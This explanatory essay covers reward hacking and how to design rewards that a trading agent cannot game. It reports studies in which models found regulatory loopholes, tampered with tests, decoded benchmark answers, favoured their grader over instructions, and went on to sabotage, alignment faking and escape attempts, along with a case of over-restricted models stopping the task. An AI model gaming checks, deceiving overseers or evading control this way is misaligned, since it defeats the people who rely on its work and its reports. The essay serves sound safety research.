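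In each round of training, the model reads the regulation, its role, the scoring rule and a list of constraints, then writes six plans for earning a high score. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second language model simulates the outcome by matching each plan to a fixed list of actions, applying set rules for their consequences, and calculating the score. The model being trained never sees the action list or the consequence rules. Whenever a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the system adds a new constraint against it to the next round's instructions.

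A plan that breaks a constraint earns nothing. Any other valid plan earns

reward = e + q

where q is a number from 0 to 1 based on how the plan's points rank among those of the six plans, and e is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it does not. The main experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, and allowed ten rounds, or 60 plans, for each setting.

In the airline setting, a traveller earns one point for each dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The trained model proposed hidden-city ticketing, which means booking a cheaper flight that connects through the real destination and getting off there. It advised travellers to take only carry-on luggage, since a checked bag would continue to the end of the ticket, and to keep frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings. This one plan matched nine of the ten amendments that had closed loopholes in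 the real rules.

The trained model found 61.25% of the known loopholes in the 32 historical settings. The table compares this result with three methods that used the same number of plans without training the model.

| Method | Historical rules | Planted loopholes | Planted, in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the untrained model for 60 plans | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Ask in rounds, adding new constraints | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
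| Combine and alter the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The untrained model found nearly nine-tenths as many historical loopholes as the trained one. Reinforcement learning raised the share of proposed strategies that matched a known loophole from 84% to 91%, but a model could find most of the loopholes just by reading the scoring rule and trying to score well. This may be the more important finding for a firm that gives a ready-made model a volume target.

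The 61.25% also applies only to the historical settings. Training did slightly worse than the best untrained method on the planted loopholes, and clearly worse in the invented worlds. A model trained on the historical settings and tested on the planted loopholes beat one trained directly on those loopholes by more than 15 percentage points, which suggests it had learned something general about exploiting rules. But that comparison uses the best of several saved versions, so it probably overstates the advantage.

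The models may have recalled some of these loopholes rather than rediscovered them. The historical loopholes were public knowledge, and the training data probably included descriptions of hidden-city ticketing. The same problem affects the drug-patent case, in which the trained model's proposals roughly followed the order of real reforms in 2003 and 2013 and then included reforms that were still only bills in 2026. The invented worlds are a better test of whether memory explains everything, and the models still found more than half of the loopholes planted in them.

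### Rules, penalties and refusals

Liu and colleagues also tried to stop the model by multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by as much as 20. This delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed how many the model eventually found. Larger penalties may have had little effect because the model's plans can make penalties unlikely. The airline plan, for example, includes advice on luggage and frequent-flyer accounts that reduces the chance of incurring one.

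Adding constraints had a similar weakness. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, the model kept finding new loopholes to the end. The airline setting produced 65 loopholes and 54 constraints. Many constraints described a strategy's visible feature instead of its mechanism, so later plans used the same mechanism while complying with the wording. The highest scores usually came early, so the later loopholes often scored lower.

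Refusals offered little protection. The model often refused when the researchers bluntly asked for a loophole, but almost never when they asked it to maximise the score. When asked to criticise the loopholes it had found, it recognised only 37% as exploitative. METR's models, by contrast, disavowed their cheating. Altering a scoring program is plainly cheating, whereas many people would defend the loophole of buying a ticket and not using the last flight.

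Whether these plans count as specification gaming depends on whose specification we consider, as with the trading agents that colluded. The airline plan gives the traveller the cheap trip he wants and exploits only the airline's conditions.

One type of planted loophole, which Liu and colleagues call an accounting loophole, is especially similar to the one a volume target creates. It appears when a rule measures performance in countable units, and their examples include splitting cases or filing duplicates to raise a caseload. Splitting a customer's order would likewise raise the number of trades without doing any more for the customer.

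The experiment relies heavily on language models as judges. In a check of 100 pairs of strategies and amendments, the judging model agreed with the human verdict on 93, although the first two human annotators agreed on only 83. Four other models trained the same way found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. Nobody submitted any plan to a real airline, agency or market, and the researchers present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of economic damage.

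### When exploiting tests spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that has learned to game coding tests can misbehave in ways that go well beyond writing bad code. They gave a model information about how to exploit its training tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. As they expected, the model learned to exploit the tests.

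When it did so, it also became worse on every other measure of misbehaviour the researchers used. It considered malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors, pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged research, according to Anthropic's summary, quoted by thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. None of this would have raised its score on the coding tests. Rogero reports that later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A firm that checked such a model only by chatting with it could therefore miss the misbehaviour.

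The study shows that learning to exploit a score can change behaviour that the score never measured. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately made exploits easy to learn.

A later Anthropic experiment, from August 2026, supports the same conclusion. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Anthropic trained a model in programming environments with known loopholes. The model learned to use them, and in simulated cybersecurity tests it also tried to escape from an isolated area and obtain login credentials. Exame stresses that Anthropic designed the experiment to study such behaviour under controlled conditions, and that the result does not mean agents in normal use look for ways around their tasks.

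### Why permission can reduce the harm

In the 2025 study, strict instructions during training not to exploit the tests made the model more likely to sabotage and lie, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Telling the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, eliminated the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to exploit the tests, according to thezvi.

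Suppose a firm tells a model never to place empty trades but rewards it for trading volume during training. Each time the model places an empty trade, it disobeys the firm and earns a high reward, so training strengthens disobedience as well as empty trading. Now suppose the firm instead tells the model that any trade counts for this exercise. The model places the same trades and earns the same reward, but with the firm's permission. Training is then less likely to strengthen a general habit of ignoring instructions.

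Rogero gives a similar explanation, that the model trains only on cases where it follows instructions, but adds that researchers do not yet understand well why the technique works. The technique also has known gaps. Dubiński and colleagues argued in April 2026 that common remedies can hide the wider misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. The Anthropic researchers recommend permission as one of several protections.

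Permission also does not fix the original problem. A model that churned with permission in training may keep churning after the firm withdraws that permission, and the firm would still lose money on every round trip. The technique limits how far the damage spreads, but the designer still needs a better reward. Rogero notes one benefit, which is that the designer can still see where the tests can be exploited, because the model has no reason to avoid the exploits.

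### Why understanding is not enough

If a model can describe a task's purpose but still exploits its wording, the explanation must be something other than ignorance of that purpose. There are three main possibilities, and more than one may apply to the same model.

An instruction can be ambiguous even to a reader who understands every word. The trading firm says it wants to serve customers, but it also names a figure of 39,000 shares. Perhaps the exchange pays a large rebate at that figure, and the firm would rather have a few empty trades than lose the rebate. A model that tops up the volume at the end of the day might have made a reasonable guess about which part of the instruction mattered more. In Thaman's experiment, 72% of the hacking episodes included explicit reasoning, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. This gives the explanation some support, but the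 reasoning could equally be an excuse.

Ambiguous wording is a poor explanation for the clearest cases. The models METR tested disavowed the strategies they used, and asking them not to cheat hardly helped. Wording also can't fully explain Gray Swan's results, because models given the same 25 scenarios had hack rates from below 1% to above 60%. Some of that range may still reflect differences in how well models infer what a vague instruction means.

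Another possible explanation is that the model treats the test itself as the task. If it takes the exercise to be artificial, it might treat finding the answer key as the way to win, much as a player might use a known glitch in a video game. Rogero describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then tried to find and decode the answers. It succeeded twice and failed in 16 other attempts. If this were the main explanation, models should behave much better in real work, but Transluce found misbehaviour in ordinary coding sessions, which counts against it.

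A model's statements about its situation are also unreliable evidence. After several security incidents during testing, Anthropic at first reported that its models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on their statements. A model may claim that nothing is real because this lets it continue with the task.

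The best-supported explanation is that training rewards the score, so if cheating succeeds in training, reinforcement learning makes it more common, whatever the instructions say. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that represents what its grader will reward and adjusts its behaviour to match. Højmark and colleagues, in a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested OpenAI's o3 model for this by giving it different assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grader would reward. When the human instructions and the grader conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed, according to Rogero. Thaman also found higher rates of hacking in models with more reinforcement learning after their initial training, though these models may differ in other ways.

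Training does not always have this effect, as EleutherAI's experiments with flawed checkers showed. In the regulatory experiment, Qwen found most of the loopholes without any training on the simulator's rewards, though its developer's earlier training may have taught it to pursue whatever score a prompt describes.

What the trading firm should change depends on why the model exploits the wording. If the instruction was ambiguous, the firm can say whether empty trades are acceptable. If the model treats tests as games, its behaviour in a simulated market may not carry over to a real one. If earlier training taught it to pursue scores, it may churn even when the firm only mentioned a volume target in the prompt and never trained the model on volume. Training on volume makes the problem harder, because each rewarded round trip teaches the model to disregard the sentence about customers.

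## How can a trading task be written so that empty trades do not pay?

In the constructed example, the bonus of $0.05 a share exceeds the $0.03 a share in fees and half-spread, so the agent trades 100 shares in each of the day's 390 minutes. The agent scores +390, and its trading costs the firm $1,560. A designer can try to repair this reward in several ways, but most create a new loophole.

### Repairs to the volume bonus

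If the designer cuts the bonus to 2 cents a share, every empty trade loses at least a cent a share and the churning stops. But the agent will also stop making useful trades that cost it more than the bonus. If it loses half a cent a share on ordinary customers, it will still serve them. If it loses 2.5 cents a share on customers who sell while the price is falling, it will turn them away, although they may need it most. The bonus has to be higher than the cost of useful trades and lower than the cost of empty ones, which is impossible if serving customers costs more than churning. Costs also change, and if the spread narrows for an hour and the cost of empty trades falls to 1.5 cents a share, the agent will start churning again in lots of 25 shares.

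The designer could instead keep the bonus at $0.05 a share but pay it on no more than 10,000 shares a day. The agent still churns up to the cap, spreading the 10,000 shares over the whole day at about 26 a minute because small lots have less price impact. It earns $500 in bonuses, pays $300 in fees and half-spread, and loses about $26 to impact, for a score of about +174. The firm's loss falls by almost 80%, to $326, but the firm is still losing money on trades that help nobody. The cap also weakens the incentive to do useful work. Once customers have brought in 10,000 shares, the agent has no reason to serve the next one at a loss of half a cent a share.

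The designer could also reward the net change in the agent's holding over the day, so that a round trip within the day earns nothing. If the agent still has to end the day with no shares, the net change is always zero and the bonus has no effect. If the designer drops that rule, the agent buys 100 shares every minute and keeps them. It scores +390 as before, but the firm ends up with 39,000 shares it never wanted. At $50 a share they are worth $1.95 million, and a 1% fall in the price costs the firm $19,500. The next day the agent can sell them all and collect the bonus again, so it can still earn bonuses for a round trip by taking two days instead of two minutes. A good market maker earns almost no bonus, because its holding barely changes over a day.

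The designer could also limit the bonus for trading with any one partner. Suppose 20 firms post offers in this market, and the bonus covers only the first 100 shares traded with each. The agent can then earn the bonus on 2,000 shares, which it trades at about five a minute for a score of +39. But this rule gives the agent a reason to trade with accomplices. Suppose one of the three cents is the fee and the other two are the half-spread. An accomplice can agree to trade at the middle price, so neither side pays the spread. A trade of 100 shares then earns $5 and costs the pair $2 in fees, which leaves $3. Thirteen accomplice accounts would double the agent's score. A learning agent can use accomplices only if its environment lets it open accounts or arrange trades, but its owner can do so, as the 200 MAY wallets on Polymarket suggest.

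### Rewarding what the volume was for

All four repairs still reward something the agent can produce without customers. The designer wanted a trader that is available and offers fair prices, and could try to reward those qualities directly.

Suppose the designer pays $1 for each minute in which the agent offers both to buy and to sell at least 100 shares, with a gap of no more than 4 cents between its prices. Requiring both sides matters because the market maker that Mohl and colleagues trained often made an attractive offer on one side only. Empty trades now earn nothing, but the agent can still choose when to make offers. If it would lose $5 a minute to better-informed traders during the 30 most turbulent minutes, withdrawing for those minutes gives up $30 in payments and avoids $150 in losses. It may also post offers and cancel them before anyone can accept. The designer can require offers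 to stay open for a minimum time and pay more in turbulent minutes, but each condition adds a number that the designer could set wrongly.

Paying for filled customer orders comes closer to the goal. In the earlier comparison of three policies, each customer share was worth $0.02 to the designer. If the designer pays that amount for each customer share and nothing for other shares, the useful trader scores 90, the idle policy 0 and the churner −1,560, which are the intended values.

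The difficulty is now deciding who counts as a customer, because an accomplice can open a customer account. An agent that can contact customers might also persuade them to trade more than they need to. If the reward ignores the price, the agent can fill customers' orders on poor terms and collect both the bonus and the profit. A broker with a list of known clients can deal with these problems much better than an anonymous exchange.

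The table assumes 6,000 customer shares in the last row and no customers in the others.

| Reward | Best policy | Score | Trading loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 a share | 100 shares a minute | +390 | $1,560 |
| $0.02 a share | No trades | 0 | $0 |
| $0.05 a share, up to 10,000 shares | About 26 shares a minute | +174 | $326 |
| $0.05 a share of net change | Buy 100 a minute and hold | +390 | $1,560, plus the risk of holding |
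| $0.05 a share, up to 100 per partner | About 5 shares a minute | +39 | $61 |
| $0.02 a customer share | Serve customers | +90 | $30 |

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who cannot foresee every loophole may still have a policy that behaves acceptably, such as a hand-written market maker. Training can then penalise the agent for moving away from that policy. The agent maximises

stated reward − λ × distance from the trusted policy

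where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Language models trained on human feedback typically use a distance called the KL divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers often estimate it for each token, a word or piece of a word, as

log(new policy's probability) − log(trusted policy's probability)

In a single choice between doing nothing, which scores 0, and making an empty trade, which scores +1, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the trusted policy's odds of making the trade by e^(1/λ). If the trusted policy makes the trade 1% of the time and λ is 1, the best policy makes it 2.7% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it makes the trade more than 99% of the time. The penalty therefore reduces churning without forbidding it, and a weak penalty has almost no effect.

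This distance compares the choices two policies make in the same situation, and small differences can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a policy in a simulated diabetes task that was only slightly more likely than the trusted one to give a little less insulin. The patient's glucose still ended up far outside the healthy range.

They recommend comparing the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each combination of state and action. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' frequencies, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If the new policy does something 50 times as often as the trusted one, the ratio is 50 but its logarithm is only 3.9, so the chi-squared divergence penalises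 unfamiliar behaviour much more heavily.

The table gives the median intended result over five training runs for four of their tasks. Higher numbers are better. In the glucose task, the intended result is health and the stated reward favours low cost, the reverse of the version described earlier.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on choices | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
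| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the trusted policy. The penalty on choices prevented most of the damage but brought no clear improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks, while the occupancy penalty improved on the trusted policy in all four tasks. These results use the λ that gave the best intended result for each method. A designer who cannot measure the intended result would have to choose λ some other way. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a value from the correlation between the stated and true rewards, but the designer would have to estimate that correlation.

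There may also be no good value of λ. Suppose the trusted policy is to stay idle. The useful trader scores 270 at a distance of 2 from it, and the churner scores 390 at a distance of 3 (both distances are invented). The useful trader beats idleness if λ is below 135 and beats the churner if λ is above 120, so only values between 120 and 135 work. If the churner's distance is 2.5, the useful trader beats it only when λ is above 240, and no value works because idleness already wins above 135.

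Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked in four small grid tasks for values of λ that ranked the intended policy above both the trusted and the hacking ones. They did ten training runs for each task, and in one task no run had such a value. In the others, the share of runs that had one ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the distance and on how the researchers constructed the policies.

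Opryshko and colleagues propose a different safeguard. Before learning from a new experience, the agent predicts how it would behave with and without learning from it, and scores both versions with its current estimate of future reward. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In seven tasks, this worked about as well as training on the true reward. But they warn that it would miss a fault that the agent's estimate already values, as with the boat in CoastRunners. A volume bonus included in the reward from the start is the same kind of fault.

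Other recent work changes what the agent is kept close to. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes resetting the trusted policy during training, which gave a higher true reward than training in a single stage. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the directions in which training can change the model, using a clean training run as the reference. In mathematical reasoning tasks, this delayed the use of shortcuts, which helps most if the designer stops training in time. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) drops the distance penalty and trains the agent for the worst case among all rewards with a given correlation to the stated one.

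### Learning a correction from people

People who cannot write a good reward may still recognise good behaviour. Learning a whole reward from their judgements takes many comparisons, so *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill) starts with the designer's flawed reward and learns only a correction.

The method trains an agent on the current reward and shows people pairs of runs, one from that agent and one from a reference policy. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the reward so that the preferred run scores higher. When the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the worse run's score rather than raise the better run's. The designer then trains the agent on the corrected reward and repeats the process. In the trading example, people would compare a day of churning with a day of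 ordinary market making, and the network could learn to cancel the bonus on empty round trips.

The researchers tested the method on traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks. It matched or beat every alternative in all four, using fewer comparisons in most. It also worked when the reference policy was random, so the designer may not need to start with a good policy.

In these tests, a program rather than people produced the preferences. It used the true reward, with some random errors, so the preferences were always based on the right measure. A person who saw only a chart of the day's volume might prefer the churner, just as people who watched the robot hand through one camera misjudged what it was doing. In the glucose task, training for longer on the corrected reward eventually made the results worse, which suggests that the correction still had faults.

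### Hard limits

A constraint rules out certain behaviour, however well it scores. One way to enforce a constraint is to penalise the agent for violating it, and to increase the penalty during training for as long as the violations continue. *IR³* (2026) proposes this method for language models, limiting how much of the reward comes from exploiting faults.

A firm could require total volume to be no more than three times customer volume. With 6,000 customer shares, that would allow 12,000 shares of empty trades. At $0.05 a share, the agent would trade all 12,000, adding about 203 to its score. Like the cap, the constraint limits the damage, but the agent can also learn from it how much churning is allowed. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints.

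Shihab and colleagues report that behavioural constraints reduced the frequency of hacking by 28.1%, the least of the four techniques they tried, and lowered performance by 5.7%. Rewarding several objectives at once reduced hacking by 41.3%. Using all the techniques together reduced it by 54.6% and lowered performance by 9.1%. The researchers expect worse results outside controlled experiments.

### Closing loopholes as they appear

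Many designers train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward when they see something wrong. This can work well when exploiting a loophole leaves clear evidence.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a patch of this kind on language models. The model must combine several numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that contains the problem and the file that contains the test. It can solve the problem honestly, change the target, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first learned from about 15,600 worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, it cheated in 96% of cases.

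The patch reduces the reward for cheating by a penalty p:

reward = 1 for an honest solution, 1 − p for a cheat that passes, and 0 for a failure

If a model solves a problem honestly with probability s and can always cheat successfully, cheating has the higher expected reward whenever s is less than 1 − p, where p is the penalty for cheating. With a penalty of 0.25, cheating is the better choice on any problem the model would solve less than 75% of the time, and a penalty of 0.75 lowers that threshold to 25%. In the experiment, larger penalties suppressed cheating more. All the penalties brought cheating below 20%, and honest performance kept improving.

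Removing the cheating examples before training gave the highest rate of correct solutions, about 78%. The researchers could remove them because they could check every answer exactly.

The penalty also depended on cheating being unusually easy to detect. In this task, a wrong answer can pass only if the model has tampered with a file, which can be detected by simply comparing files. An empty trade leaves no such evidence, because each half of a round trip looks like an ordinary purchase or sale.

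A designer can patch only the loopholes somebody has noticed. In Liu and colleagues' airline experiment, new ones appeared even after 54 constraints. Each patch also makes the reward more complicated. In a controlled experiment by Shihab and colleagues, complex rewards increased hacking by 9.4%, while rewards closely aligned with the true objective reduced it by 31.2%. It may therefore be better to replace a poor measure than to keep patching it.

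### Changing the instructions

When the agent is a language model, the designer can keep the same reward and change what the model reads during training. Khalifa and colleagues added instructions that prohibited editing the tests. Cheating fell below 20%, faster than it had with the penalties, but the model also became much worse at the task. Its rate of correct solutions settled at around 40% with the milder instruction and fell to zero with the stricter one.

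The strict instruction would have looked like a success if cheating were the only measure. The collapse may have occurred because the model became reluctant to edit any file, even though an honest solution requires an edit. A trading agent told never to place empty trades might similarly stop trading altogether.

This was one model and one task, so other models may respond differently, although strict instructions also backfired in Anthropic's 2025 study.

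### Checks before trusting a score

The easiest way to check a reward is to work out by hand, before any training, what an idle policy and a churning policy would score. Under the original reward, the idle policy scores 0, the churning policy +390 and the useful trader +270. The designer should reject this reward because churning scores higher than useful trading. After each repair, the designer should repeat the check with a policy that exploits the repair. For example, rewarding net change lowers the churning policy's score to −1,560, but scoring an agent that buys and holds shows that the reward can still be exploited.

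In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, applied much the same idea to tests of AI agents. They audited eight influential benchmarks with an agent that exploited the scoring systems instead of doing the tasks. The agent did not solve a single task, but it scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, according to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. The team blames poor isolation between the agents and the systems that score them.

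This agent's results show that a high score on these benchmarks did not prove that an agent had done the work. Because the researchers built the agent to exploit the benchmarks, its scores are not evidence that any published result came from cheating. An agent that does nothing useful should score close to zero, and designers can test for this before they publish a benchmark.

The designer should also track a measure of the intended result that does not affect the reward. For the trading agent, this could be the share of customer orders it fills at the best available price. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a record of training cannot replace such a measure. They study models rewarded when an automatic checker accepts an answer. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are wrong in another. The checker gives the same rewards in both,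 so training produces the same record. A monitor that reads only this record, with no other information about which answers are correct, raises the alarm equally often in both cases.

The score can then rise while the results get worse. If the checker accepts 60% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, 54% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If it accepts 80% but 40% of those are wrong, the figure falls to 48%. Moya and colleagues audit a sample of accepted answers to establish whether they are really correct, and use the results to adjust training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

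Another check compares total volume with the net change in holding. The churner trades 39,000 shares and ends with the holding it started with, while the agent that buys and holds has a net change as large as its volume. A large gap between the two figures is a reason to look more closely, but a good market maker also shows a large gap. The average result per share helps to distinguish them, since the churner loses 4 cents per share and the useful trader loses half a cent.

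Finally, somebody should review what the agent did on a random sample of days and on its highest-scoring days. If the agent churns on one day in a hundred, a random sample of 100 days has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The highest-scoring days may reveal the problem sooner, because an exploit often raises the score.

Software can help a designer choose what to read. The July 2025 study by Shihab and colleagues combined six detectors, which look for signs such as unusual sequences of actions or a stated reward that rises while the true objective does not. On the expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of the combined detectors' flags were correct and they caught 81.7% of the hacking, compared with 72.4% and 67.1% for the best general-purpose method for finding anomalies. Hacking usually appeared between episodes 200 and 800, and suddenly in about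 a quarter of cases, so a designer should check during training as well as at the end.

The detection framework needs a well-defined true objective. This is an important limit, because a designer who could easily measure that objective would probably have used it as the reward. Shihab and colleagues also warn that agents may learn to evade the detectors, and that results may be worse in real use than in simulations.

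The accuracy figures also depend on how common hacking is. Hacking occurred in 21.3% of the labelled episodes, and at that rate the reported figures imply that the detectors wrongly flag about 6% of honest episodes. If only 1% of 10,000 episodes involved hacking, they would catch about 82 of the 100 cases but also flag about 600 honest episodes. Only about one flag in eight would be correct, so someone would have to read the flagged episodes before changing the reward.
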